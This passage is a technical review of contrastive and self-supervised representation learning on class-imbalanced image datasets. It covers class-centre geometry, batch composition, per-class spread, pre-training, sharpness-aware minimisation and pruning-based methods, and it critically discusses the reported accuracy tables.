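SupCon has no weight vectors, so the relevant angles are between class centres. Kini and colleagues (2023) measured these angles to test whether a final ReLU would produce the orthogonal frame that their theorem predicts. They used step and long-tailed versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, at ρ = 1, 10 and 100. Half the classes in each step set were small.

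Their distance measure starts from a table G of the dot products between every pair of class centres. In an orthogonal frame, this table has equal values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, like the identity matrix I. The distance is

$$\Delta = \left\| \frac{G}{\|G\|_F} - \frac{I}{\|I\|_F} \right\|_F$$

where the norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by the norms removes the overall scale, so Δ is zero exactly when all centres have the same length and meet at right angles.

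With ten classes, Δ is 1.17 if all the centres coincide and 0.92 if five minority centres coincide while every other pair is at right angles. Δ measures distance from one particular symmetric shape, so a regular simplex of ten centres scores 0.32 even though it treats all classes equally. The measure also becomes less sensitive to single pairs as the number of classes grows. If just two classes merge and all the others are at right angles, Δ is 0.42 with ten classes but only 0.14 with a hundred. Δ could therefore be low on CIFAR-100 even if a few pairs had merged.

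Without the ReLU, the arrangement that SupCon produced on MNIST changed markedly as ρ rose from 1 to 100. With the ReLU, Δ fell towards zero during training on all four datasets, for both imbalance shapes and at every ratio, about as fast on imbalanced data as on balanced data. The average cosine between class centres ended mostly around 0.01, or an angle of about 89.4 degrees. The features of each class also clustered closely around their centre.

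Kini and colleagues checked the theorem more directly by training a ResNet-18 on 1,000 MNIST images, all in one batch. The loss fell to the theorem's lower bound. In a similar test at temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 10, the network's features reached right angles faster at lower temperatures. The theorem gives the same optimum at every temperature, but a network trained at a high temperature may still be far from it when training ends.

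A standard ResNet encoder already ends in a ReLU, but the projection head usually reintroduces negative values because its last layer is linear. In practice, the change therefore means adding a ReLU at the end of the head.

### Symmetric training features and test accuracy

Kini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks whose projection head either did or did not end in a ReLU. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre in the representation before the head. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

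| Training set | CIFAR-10, no ReLU | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-100, no ReLU | CIFAR-100, ReLU | Tiny ImageNet, no ReLU | Tiny ImageNet, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 91.9 | 92.0 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Step, ρ = 10 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Long-tailed, ρ = 10 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 57.1 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| Step, ρ = 100 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
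| Long-tailed, ρ = 100 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 39.7 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

With the ReLU, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.3% on balanced data to 43.8% on the step set and 39.7% on the long-tailed set at ρ = 100. Symmetric training features therefore do not prevent a large drop in test accuracy. Long weight vectors for common classes can't explain the drop, because a nearest-centre classifier has no weight vectors. If the 50 common classes in the step set kept an average accuracy of about 72%, the 50 rare ones would average about 15%. Each rare class had five training images, and the features of its test images can scatter widely even when those of its training images coincide.

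The geometry and accuracy results on CIFAR-100 come from different networks, which weakens this comparison. Kini and colleagues measured the geometry on the larger ResNet-34, without a projection head. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, however, they report geometry and accuracy for the same runs. Networks trained on step-imbalanced data with random cropping and flipping approached the orthogonal frame, though somewhat more slowly than without cropping. Their accuracy was 83.3% at ρ = 10 and 64.2% at ρ = 100.

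On CIFAR-100, the long-tailed set gave lower accuracy than the step set, but this does not show that a long tail is harder than a step, because the long-tailed set is also smaller. At ρ = 100, it has about 10,850 images, while the step set has 25,250. On CIFAR-10, the long-tailed set gave higher accuracy than the step set, even though it has only half as many images.

Comparing networks with and without the ReLU is a better test of whether symmetry helps, since both train on the same class sizes. Accuracy was higher with the ReLU in seven of the twelve imbalanced cases and lower in five. The one large gain was 6.9 points on the CIFAR-10 step set at ρ = 100, well above the variation between runs. The next largest, 2.5 points on long-tailed CIFAR-100, was about the size of that variation. The table supports Kini and colleagues' conclusion that the ReLU does not compromise accuracy, but it doesn't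 show a general benefit.

The large gain on the CIFAR-10 step set, seven points, is partly consistent with the theory. At the temperature used in the experiment, 0.1, SupCon without a ReLU should leave the set's minority centres about 81 degrees apart, and adding the ReLU should widen the angle to 90. But nine degrees seems a small difference for a gain of that size, so the ReLU may also change how training proceeds.

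Accuracy was also lower on the vectors after the projection head, which are the most symmetric in the network and the ones the theorem describes. With the ReLU, classifying from these vectors instead of those before the head barely changed accuracy on balanced data but lowered it by 2 to 7 points at ρ = 100. On the CIFAR-10 step set, accuracy was 67.1% before the head and 59.8% after it.

### Batches with missing classes

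A contrastive loss compares only images that share a batch. In batches of 128 from the CIFAR-10 step set at ρ = 100, a given minority class with 50 images is missing about 78% of the time:

$$\left(1-\frac{128}{25{,}250}\right)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

In the long-tailed set of 12,406 images, the same calculation gives about 60% for the smallest class. Batches with at least two different truck images are even rarer, making up only about 3% of batches in the step set, or about five per epoch.

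Kini and colleagues tested the effect of this on a ResNet-18 with a final ReLU, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. They compared three ways of forming batches:

- **Fixed batches.** They divided the images into batches once and kept the same division throughout training. The class centres did not reach right angles, and the failure was worst at high imbalance. In the step set at ρ = 100, a fixed division spreads the 50 trucks over about 44 batches.
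- **Reshuffled batches.** They drew a new division in every epoch. The centres came much closer to right angles, but in some epochs they moved sharply away again.
- **Fixed batches with binding images.** They chose one image from each class and added the same ten images to every batch. The centres approached right angles quickly and steadily, even without reshuffling.

Binding corrects the geometry because it meets both of the theorem's conditions on batches. Every truck image shares a batch with the same reference truck image, and every batch contains all ten classes.

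Some of the improvement may come from rebalancing. Adding the reference truck to every batch raises the average number of trucks per batch in the step set from 0.25 to 1.25, and that truck serves as an anchor each time. A control that added a different random truck to each batch would show how much of the improvement depends on using the same one.

Larger batches don't remove the problem when there are many small classes. On the CIFAR-100 step set at ρ = 100, a class with five images is missing from about 81% of batches of 1,024. Kini and colleagues found that right angles were hard to reach when a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100 with reshuffling alone, especially on step sets with a high ratio, and that binding helped. Their main results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also used binding, so they don't show what ordinary batches would have produced. DenseNet-40, a much smaller network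 with about 200,000 parameters, often needed binding even on CIFAR-10.

Adding ten images to a batch of 128 makes it 8% larger. For ImageNet-LT, binding would add a thousand images to every batch, about four times the batch of 256 that Jeong and colleagues used. The learned class prototypes in BCL represent every class as a negative with less computation, but they don't add real images of the rare classes.

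Adding binding images improved the feature geometry but did not improve test accuracy. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with reshuffled batches, accuracy went from 67.8% to 68.1% at ρ = 100, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and stayed at 85.0% at ρ = 10.

### The spread within common and rare classes

More recent measurements, including those by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), also show that networks trained with contrastive losses lose their symmetric feature geometry when class sizes are uneven. When Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested three ImageNet classes of uneven size, only FBCL kept the class centres 120 degrees apart. Their small network mapped each image to a point on a circle, so the result is weak evidence for what happens with a thousand classes in a high-dimensional space.

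Jeong and colleagues also measured the spread of each class, which they defined as the variance of its representations around their centre divided by the total variance of all representations. Rare classes usually had a larger spread than common ones, as one would expect if the loss pulls images within a common class together more strongly.

An ablation study removed FBCL's components one at a time to find out which part matters. FBCL averages over all positives of an anchor, over the negatives of each class, and over the anchors of each class. The table gives the spread and the accuracy on ImageNet-LT, averaged over three runs.

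| Loss | Spread, many-shot | Spread, few-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 0.189 | 0.357 | 36.1% | 55.78% |
| BCL | 0.167 | 0.362 | 36.2% | 56.03% |
| FBCL without balanced negatives | 0.368 | 0.509 | 36.2% | 55.92% |
| FBCL without averaging over positives | 0.597 | 0.602 | 35.5% | 55.35% |
| FBCL | 0.196 | 0.339 | 37.5% | 56.64% |

The variant without averaging over positives had almost the same spread in common and rare classes, but it had the lowest accuracy, both overall (55.35%) and on the rare classes. Each of its anchors has only one positive, as in SimCLR, so its contrastive loss does not pull different images of a class together, and every class stays widely scattered.

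A small spread does not guarantee high accuracy. Removing the balanced negatives from FBCL raised the spread of rare classes to 0.509, compared with 0.357 for SupCon, yet the two losses had almost the same accuracy on those classes. Full FBCL had the highest accuracy and the smallest spread for rare classes, but its overall accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than BCL's.

The training method may hide some of the effect. These networks made predictions with the cross-entropy head of a joint branch, so the contrastive loss could affect accuracy only through the shared encoder. That may be why all five results lie within 1.3 points of each other even though the spread of common classes varies more than threefold.

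Jeong and colleagues found a different pattern on artificial data with five classes of 500, 250, 100, 50 and 25 points. FBCL nearly equalised the spread across classes, with 0.41 for the largest class and 0.44 for the three smallest, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 for BCL. It also had the highest average accuracy, at 75.5% against 74.1% for both BCL and SupCon. But accuracy varied by two to three points between runs, so this small lead could be due to chance.

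On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, the variant without averaging over positives again had the lowest accuracy, at 51.4%. Its common classes were slightly more spread out than its rare ones (0.66 against 0.60). SupCon's accuracy was almost the same, at 51.5%, although its features were arranged very differently, with spreads of 0.21 for common classes and 0.42 for rare ones.

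## Experiments comparing self-supervised and supervised training on uneven data

Cross-entropy and SupCon use class labels, so class sizes affect their losses directly. Self-supervised losses do not use labels, and several groups have asked whether imbalance harms self-supervised training less. There is some evidence that self-supervised networks lose less accuracy than supervised ones when an uneven training set replaces a balanced one, and weaker evidence that they are more accurate when both are trained on uneven data.

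### Unlabelled pre-training before labelled training

In *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, Yang and Xu (2020) first trained a network on an imbalanced dataset with self-supervision, then trained the whole network again on the same images with labels. They compared it with networks trained only with labels. On CIFAR, the self-supervised stage was rotation prediction, in which the network learns to identify which of four rotations was applied to an image. On ImageNet-LT, it was MoCo, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a queue of earlier images, not just the current batch.

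The table gives their error rates on step sets in which half the classes are rare.

| Labelled stage | CIFAR-10, ρ = 10 | CIFAR-10, ρ = 100 | CIFAR-100, ρ = 10 | CIFAR-100, ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.5% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 61.5% |
| Cross-entropy after pre-training | 12.0% | 27.3% | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Margin loss, late reweighting | 12.2% | 23.1% | 40.5% | 54.6% |
| The same after pre-training | 11.8% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 54.3% |

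With ordinary cross-entropy, pre-training lowered the error by up to 9.4 percentage points. Yang and Xu note that the gain tends to grow with the imbalance, which is true in percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 it shrinks as a share of the error, from 31% at ρ = 10 to 26% at ρ = 100. They report no result for balanced data, and they didn't give the networks without pre-training extra epochs to make up for the missing stage. So the experiment can't separate protection against imbalance from the general benefit of more training.

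Pre-training added almost nothing when the labelled stage already corrected for imbalance with Cao and colleagues' margin loss and late reweighting. On these sets, the two methods seem to remove mostly the same errors. On ImageNet-LT, more of the gain remained when training also corrected for imbalance. MoCo pre-training lowered a ResNet-50's error from 61.6% to 54.4%, and from 52.7% to 48.7% when Yang and Xu also retrained the classifier with balanced sampling.

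Rotation prediction, a non-contrastive method, was the best pre-training on CIFAR. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 50, it cut the error from 25.2% to 21.8%, while MoCo only reached 24.2%. MoCo did better on ImageNet-LT, with an error of 54.4% compared with 55.7% for rotation prediction. Yang and Xu suggest that MoCo needs many negatives, which a small, uneven dataset can't provide.

They also offer a theorem, which is weaker support than it looks. Two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions with the same centre, but the common class has more than three times the variance of the rare one. Under their assumptions, a linear classifier on the raw points has an error of at least 25%. They then assume that self-supervision has already produced the feature

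$$Z = k_1\|X\|^2 + k_2$$

which is exactly what separates the two clouds, since points of the common class lie further out. A threshold halfway between the two class averages of Z then has an error that falls exponentially with d. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image as dimensions, even a single rare example would usually put the threshold close to the right place. The theorem therefore shows that a good feature makes imbalance nearly harmless. It doesn't explain why training without labels would find that feature, or why training with labels would miss it.

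### Balance between classes

In *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared the representations learned by encoders trained with either a supervised loss or a self-supervised contrastive loss, on several datasets ranging from balanced to long-tailed. They called a feature space balanced if a linear classifier could separate every class about equally well. The supervised encoders lost a lot of accuracy as the data became uneven, while the contrastive encoders remained stable. Encoders with more balanced feature spaces also generalised better, which led the team to design a loss that combines labels with contrastive training.

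*Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the same measurement to evaluate SimCLR trained on ImageNet-LT and on a balanced set of the same size. A linear probe was trained on balanced data and scored separately for common and rare classes.

| Encoder's training set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 58.0% | 56.0% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet-LT | 58.6% | 55.7% | 56.7% |

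The balanced row controls for differences in difficulty between the three groups. The long tail made hardly any difference here, but Jiang and colleagues also built sets on which SimCLR became less accurate on the rare classes.

These numbers don't measure what a user with only the uneven labels could achieve. The probe was trained on all of ImageNet, which has about 1,280 labelled images per class, even for classes where the encoder had seen only five images. In their earlier study, Kang, Xie and colleagues retrained a supervised network's classifier on the uneven set and reached only 27.0% on the few-shot classes. Most of the gap between 56.7% and 27.0% can't be credited to self-supervision, because the two classifiers were trained on such different sets of labels.

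### Equal-sized balanced sets on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, giving supervised and self-supervised encoders the same uneven sets, balanced sets of equal size, and balanced probe data. Their self-supervised methods were MoCo v2 and SimSiam. SimSiam trains a network to predict the representation of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy. It uses no negatives, so it isn't contrastive in the sense used for SimCLR. When they compared balanced and uneven training sets, they used SimSiam on CIFAR-10 and tested a contrastive loss only on ImageNet.

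If A(n, ρ) is the accuracy after training on n images with imbalance ratio ρ, the relative gap is

$$\Delta(n,\rho)=\frac{A(n,1)-A(n,\rho)}{A(n,1)}$$

This measure is the share of the balanced encoder's accuracy lost when the same number of images is spread unevenly across classes. The next table shows it for linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet. The long-tailed sets are ImageNet-LT (ρ = 256) and thinned versions of it.

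| Images | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, long-tailed | Gap | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, long-tailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 54.3% | 52.9% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 49.5% | 1.8% |
| 87,000 | 51.6% | 49.6% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 43.2% | 0.7% |
| 58,000 | 46.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 40.9% | 39.5% | 3.4% |
| 29,000 | 40.5% | 37.3% | 7.9% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 1.1% |
| 14,000 | 26.3% | 24.9% | 5.3% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 1.0% |

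MoCo v2 has the smaller gap in all five rows. On average, it loses 0.7 points to imbalance, while supervised training loses 2.0. At the full size, the difference is small (0.9 points against 1.4), and MoCo v2's gap varies between 0.3 and 1.4 points with no pattern. Liu and colleagues repeated only the evaluations with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The consistent direction across rows is decent evidence that the difference is real, but not of its exact size.

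Although the supervised encoder was more sensitive to imbalance, at every size except the smallest it was more accurate when trained on the long-tailed set than MoCo v2 was when trained on the balanced one. These results favor the supervised encoder for classifying ImageNet objects when labels are available.

Liu and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders were more accurate than supervised ones when transferred to other tasks. They fine-tuned the ImageNet encoders on four image collections (birds, cars, aircraft and pets) and averaged the results. After pretraining on 116,000 long-tailed images, MoCo v2 scored 80.2% and the supervised encoder 75.5%. With 14,000 images, the scores were 77.3% and 57.8%. Imbalance lowered the supervised encoders' accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points. MoCo v2 and SimSiam never lost more than half a point, and sometimes scored higher after training on the uneven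 set. SimSiam uses no negative pairs and was about as robust as MoCo v2, so negatives apparently don't explain the robustness.

The results were similar when the networks had to locate objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard object detection benchmark. Imbalance lowered MoCo v2's scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points and those of supervised training by 0.5 to 2.2.

In the ImageNet comparison, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the original classes and fine-tuning on the new ones, so the evaluation method changed along with the images. The evaluation method can decide which encoder ranks higher. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, SimCLR beat cross-entropy only after fine-tuning. The higher transfer scores of self-supervised encoders may therefore owe as much to fine-tuning as to the new images. Fine-tuning isn't the whole explanation, though, because the self-supervised encoder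 was still more accurate when Liu and colleagues tested transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 with a linear probe.

MoCo v2 does lose some accuracy at higher imbalance ratios, but less than supervised training. In the harsher version of ImageNet-LT, with three images in the rarest class and about 80,000 in all, MoCo v2 reached 40.6% and supervised training 46.1%. Liu and colleagues list no balanced result at that size, but interpolating between their balanced results for 58,000 and 87,000 images gives about 42.9% for MoCo v2 and 50.3% for supervised training. Compared with these estimates, MoCo v2 lost roughly 2 points and supervised training 4.

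All these figures are averages over classes, so an encoder that got worse on rare classes and better on common ones could have a relative gap of zero. Interpreting the gap therefore also requires class-by-class measurements like those of Kang, Li and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also tried the two-stage approach of Yang and Xu. They pre-trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-LT, fine-tuned with its uneven labels and then retrained the classifier with balanced sampling. This gave 55.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for supervised training followed by the same classifier retraining. Their fine-tuning used RandAugment, a set of strong random image alterations. If the supervised baseline was trained without RandAugment, part of the three-point difference is due to it.

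### The step set and reweighted sharpness

Liu and colleagues report only SimSiam results for a step-imbalanced dataset. Their text describes five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50, so ρ = 100. But the heading of their results table gives a ratio of 0.02, which is ρ = 50 and would mean 100 images per rare class, so one of the two must be wrong. Their exponentially imbalanced dataset has ρ = 100.

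Besides accuracy, the experiments measured the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the self-supervised loss on new images and on training images. A large gap means that the encoder has overfitted.

| Training | Step, accuracy | Step, gap for common classes | Step, gap for rare classes | Exponential, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 84.3% | 0.035 | 0.081 | 81.4% |
| SimSiam with SAM | 84.7% | 0.044 | 0.075 | 82.1% |
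| SimSiam with reweighted SAM | 85.6% | 0.037 | 0.066 | 82.7% |
| SimSiam, balanced set of equal size | 85.8% | 0.038 | 0.037 | 82.0% |

Imbalance lowered SimSiam's accuracy by 1.5 points on the step set and 0.6 on the exponential one. Even if the whole drop on the step set came from the five rare classes, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3 points on average. That is a small drop, given that the balanced set has at least 25 times as many images of them. But again the probe was trained on 5,000 labelled images of every class. The result shows that SimSiam is robust to step-shaped imbalance, but without a supervised encoder trained on the same step set, it doesn't show whether SimSiam is more robust than supervised training.

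The generalisation gap for rare classes is still more than twice that for common classes, a difference that disappears on balanced data. Cao and colleagues had addressed such overfitting by giving rare classes wider margins, which requires labels. Liu and colleagues adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to address it without labels.

SAM looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change to them, because such solutions tend to generalise better. It first finds the small change ε that raises the loss most, and then updates the network to reduce the loss at that shifted point. In the reweighted version, rare images count more in the first step:

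$$\min_{\phi}\ \hat L(\phi+\epsilon_w),\qquad \epsilon_w=\arg\max_{\|\epsilon\|<s}\ \epsilon^{\top}\nabla_\phi \hat L_w(\phi)$$

Here φ denotes the encoder's weights, s limits the size of the change, L̂ is the ordinary training loss, and L̂_w is the same loss with image i weighted by w_i. There are no labels, so each image's rarity has to be inferred. The method trains an encoder in the ordinary way, estimates the density of the representation space around each image, and sets w_i to that density raised to a negative power, so images with few neighbours get large weights. An odd photograph of an airplane might also get a large weight, so the method targets unusual images, many of which presumably come from rare classes.

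Reweighted SAM raised accuracy by 1.3 points on both the exponential and step sets. Liu and colleagues write that it surpasses SimSiam on balanced data, but this is true only for the exponential set. Overfitting on rare classes fell about a third of the way to the balanced level. On ImageNet-LT, the method raised MoCo v2's average transfer accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4%, although imbalance had caused practically no loss there, and plain SAM accounted for 0.6 of the 1.1 points. The method may therefore be a good regulariser in general. Running it on balanced data would show how much of its benefit is specific to imbalance.

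### Features that common classes do not need

Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the features each kind of training extracts from the common classes. A supervised network only needs features that tell the common classes apart. With 5,000 automobiles and 5,000 airplanes, detecting wings may be enough. A self-supervised network has to recognise individual photographs, so it also learns features that vary within a class, such as the shape of a cargo bed. If trucks differ from automobiles in such a feature, the network can learn it from pickups among the automobiles, however few trucks there are.

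They prove that this can happen in a model with three classes. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular directions of length one in d dimensions. Images of the three classes are

$$x=e_1-q\tau e_2+s\xi,\qquad x=-e_1-q\tau e_2+s\xi,\qquad x=e_2+s\xi$$

where q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, ξ is random noise, τ = d^(1/5) and s = d^(−1/5). The first two classes are common. Direction e₁ separates them from each other, while e₂ varies within both and is of no use for telling them apart. The third class is rare, with at most d^(1/5) training images, and recognising it requires e₂.

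Suppose d is 100,000. Then τ is 10, s is 0.1 and there are at most ten rare images.

1. The supervised learner is a two-layer linear network with the smallest weights that classify every training image with a fixed margin. Using e₂ to pick out the rare images takes a weight vector of length about 1.
2. The noise in each image has a length of about 0.1 × √100,000 ≈ 32, far more than the signal. A weight vector made from the noise of the ten rare images can pick them out with a length of only √10/32 ≈ 0.1.
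3. The smallest weights therefore memorise the noise and largely ignore e₂. New images of the rare class have different noise, so the memorised direction doesn't help with them.
4. The self-supervised learner brings two noisy copies of each image together under a penalty on large weights. Its solution keeps the directions in which the training images are most spread out. The mean squared value is about 50 along e₂, 1 along e₁ and 0.01 along any noise direction, so it finds e₂ first.

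The theorem states that, with high probability, the supervised features' total squared overlap with e₂ is at most of order d^(−1/10), which goes to zero as d grows. The part of e₂ that the self-supervised features capture is at least 1 minus a term of order d^(−1/5), so it goes to one.

The result depends heavily on step 4, where the feature that the rare class needs is the model's strongest variation across the whole training set, 50 times as strong as the difference between the common classes. If the common classes varied more in other ways, such as background or lighting, a learner with room for only a few directions would keep those and drop e₂. The self-supervised learner in the theorem is also a simplified variant of SimSiam, with no negatives or temperature, so the proof doesn't carry over to SimCLR's loss.

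To test the idea on images, Liu and colleagues built a dataset from halves of CIFAR-10 photographs. The five common classes had 5,000 images each. The left half showed an object of the class, and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. The five rare classes had ten images each (ρ = 500), with a blank left half and the object on the right. A network needs only the left half to recognize the common classes and only the right half to recognize the rare ones.

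They trained one ResNet-50 on this set with labels and another with SimCLR, leaving out the usual mirroring so that the left and right sides of the images weren't swapped. They then froze both encoders, trained linear classifiers on top of them using 25,000 images of the five rare classes, and tested the classifiers on new images of those classes. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy on this test.

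| Encoder's training | Accuracy on the rare classes |
|---|---|
| SimCLR on the whole set | 70.1% |
| Supervised on the whole set | 44.3% |
| Supervised on the 50 rare images only | 36.5% |

The last encoder did about as well as one with random weights, so 50 images were too few to learn anything useful from. The supervised encoder gained only 8 points from 25,000 additional images, and SimCLR gained far more from the same images. Maps of the regions that the networks responded to are consistent with this, since the supervised network responded mostly to the left halves and SimCLR responded to both halves.

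This experiment clearly demonstrates that the mechanism can work in a real network with a contrastive loss, but its design favours that result. If the random right halves came evenly from all ten classes, about 12,500 of them showed objects from the supposedly rare classes, so SimCLR could learn what frogs and ships look like from thousands of unlabelled examples. In ordinary long-tailed CIFAR-10, photographs of airplanes don't have ships pasted into them, so whatever the encoder learns about ships from other classes has to come from shared parts, textures and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gap on ImageNet-LT the mechanism explains.

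### Later tests

More recent work mostly starts from the opposite observation, that imbalance does harm self-supervised training. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Paradigm Synergy* that SimCLR scored over 10 points lower on long-tailed CIFAR-10 than on the balanced version, and that accuracy on some rare classes fell below 30%. If the balanced version was the full CIFAR-10, part of that drop would come from having less data, since the long-tailed set had only 11,165 images, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier work by Liu and colleagues.

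Their results with different probes are more informative. The encoders below were trained on the same kind of long-tailed set at ρ = 100, and only the labelled images for the probe differ.

| SimCLR encoder | Probe on the full balanced set | Probe on the long-tailed set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 49.8% | 31.2% |

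Replacing the balanced probe data with uneven data lowers accuracy by 13 to 19 points, a far larger drop than imbalance caused for the encoders in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Cui and colleagues' 32-layer network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy on almost the same long-tailed sets, reached 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100. The architectures differ, but a frozen SimCLR encoder doesn't seem to beat plain supervised training on these sets when the only labels available are uneven. Yang and Xu's results suggest that a corrected probe or fine-tuning might change that.

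The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) contrasts Liu and colleagues with a study of four medical imaging tasks in which supervised learning often beat self-supervised learning on small, uneven training sets. The survey treats the two as contradictory and the question as open. They conflict less than it implies, because the medical study concerns which method scores higher, while Liu and colleagues' robustness claim concerns how much accuracy each method loses on uneven data. Their one real disagreement is that MoCo v2 was more accurate than supervised learning on the smallest ImageNet sets, while supervised learning was often more accurate on the small medical sets. The medical tasks had two classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so "small" may mean very different numbers of images per class. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025)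 compared SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of CIFAR, and used the result to argue for adding images from outside the dataset.

Two papers from 2026 examine the role of the batch. Self-supervised methods need something to spread the representations out, or all images would end up at the same point. SimCLR uses the negatives in the batch for this, but a small batch often has no images from a rare class. *IConE* (2026) instead stores a vector for every training image and uses it even when the image isn't in the batch. In tests with batches of 64 images and half the classes rare, it scored highest at every imbalance ratio tested, with its largest lead on the rare classes.

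Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, instead compute the spreading force from the whole dataset at intervals and store a target position for each image. They removed images from some classes in sets of small medical images and measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the classifier recognises, on those classes. With a linear probe, recall was 10.3 points higher than with SimCLR and 8.6 points higher than with a version of SIGReg, a newer method that has no negatives and pushes representations towards a bell-shaped distribution. Part of this gain is general, since the method also raised accuracy on two-dimensional biomedical images by 6.6 and 5.4 points without the added imbalance.

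These experiments compare self-supervised methods with one another, so they don't test whether labels make imbalance worse. They do show that part of the weakness on rare classes comes from small batches and can be repaired. Almpanakis and Kreshuk also found a part that can't be repaired this way. They calculated the spreading force on rare-class images exactly, from the whole dataset, and compared it with the force under equal class weights. The gap between the two grew as they removed more images from the rare classes. So even when it is calculated from the whole dataset, a self-supervised loss depends on class sizes, because a common class contributes more images to push away from. Weighting the classes equally would remove this dependence, but it requires class labels, which self-supervised training doesn't use.

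## Theory and pruning experiments on how rare features are learned

Class sizes affect self-supervised contrastive training through both the anchors and the negatives. In long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100, airplanes serve as anchors 100 times as often as trucks, so a feature that occurs only in trucks, such as a cargo bed, has few chances to change the network's weights. About 40% of an airplane's negatives are other airplanes, so the network has to learn fine differences between airplanes to lower the loss. Only 0.4% of a truck's negatives are other trucks, so coarse features are enough to tell a truck from nearly all of its negatives.

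Researchers have tried to correct this problem without labels by pruning the network, rearranging its representations, or varying the temperature. These methods are based on different explanations of the problem.

### The gap between common and rare classes

Jiang and colleagues found that SimCLR had nearly equal accuracy on common and rare classes on ImageNet-LT, but this did not hold on smaller datasets. The table compares encoders trained on long-tailed sets with encoders trained on balanced sets of the same size, using the accuracy of a linear probe trained on either all the labels of the full balanced dataset or 1% of them. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

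| Encoder's training set | Common, all labels | Rare, all labels | Common, 1% of labels | Rare, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 82.9% | 77.5% | 77.1% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 78.2% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 46.8% | 46.3% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 50.1% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet-100, balanced | 68.9% | 61.9% | 48.8% | 41.1% |
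| ImageNet-100, long-tailed | 69.5% | 59.7% | 48.4% | 35.2% |

Imbalance widened the gap on CIFAR-10 only from 5.4 to 6.8 points when the probe was trained on all the labels, but from 5.7 to 21.9 points when it was trained on 1% of them, about 50 images per class. The encoder had apparently learned something about the rare classes, but the probe needed many labelled examples to use it.

The gap widened in the same way on an exponential version of ImageNet with 229,700 images, from 2.1 points with all the labels to 8.0 with 1% of them. The near-equal accuracies on ImageNet-LT may therefore be due in large part to the large number of labels used to train the probe.

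### Contrasting a network with its pruned copy

Pruning a network means setting its smallest weights to zero. Hooker and colleagues had found in 2020 that pruning a supervised classifier does most harm to its predictions on rare and unusual images. Jiang and colleagues used this to find such images without labels. Their method, self-damaging contrastive learning (SDCLR), changes SimCLR as follows:

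1. At the start of each epoch, make a pruned copy of the current network. The default is to remove 90% of the weights on CIFAR and 30% on ImageNet.
2. Make two altered copies of each image. Pass one through the full network and the other through the pruned one.
3. Compute the usual contrastive loss between the two sets of outputs.
4. Update the weights. The two networks share every weight that survived pruning, and the full network also updates the rest.

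The loss on an image is about the same as in SimCLR if pruning barely changes the image's representation, but it rises if pruning changes the representation so much that the image's two copies no longer match.

The extra weight the image gets depends on the temperature. The pull on a positive pair is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the positive's share of the softmax. If an anchor has 1,000 negatives at cosine similarity 0 and pruning lowers the positive's similarity from 0.9 to 0.6, then at τ = 0.1, 1 − p rises more than sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.71. At τ = 0.5, it stays above 0.99, so the pull hardly changes.

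Jiang and colleagues checked which images pruning affects in an encoder trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100. They took the 1% of test images whose representations changed most. Common classes made up a small share of these images throughout training, while the rarest classes' share tended to grow.

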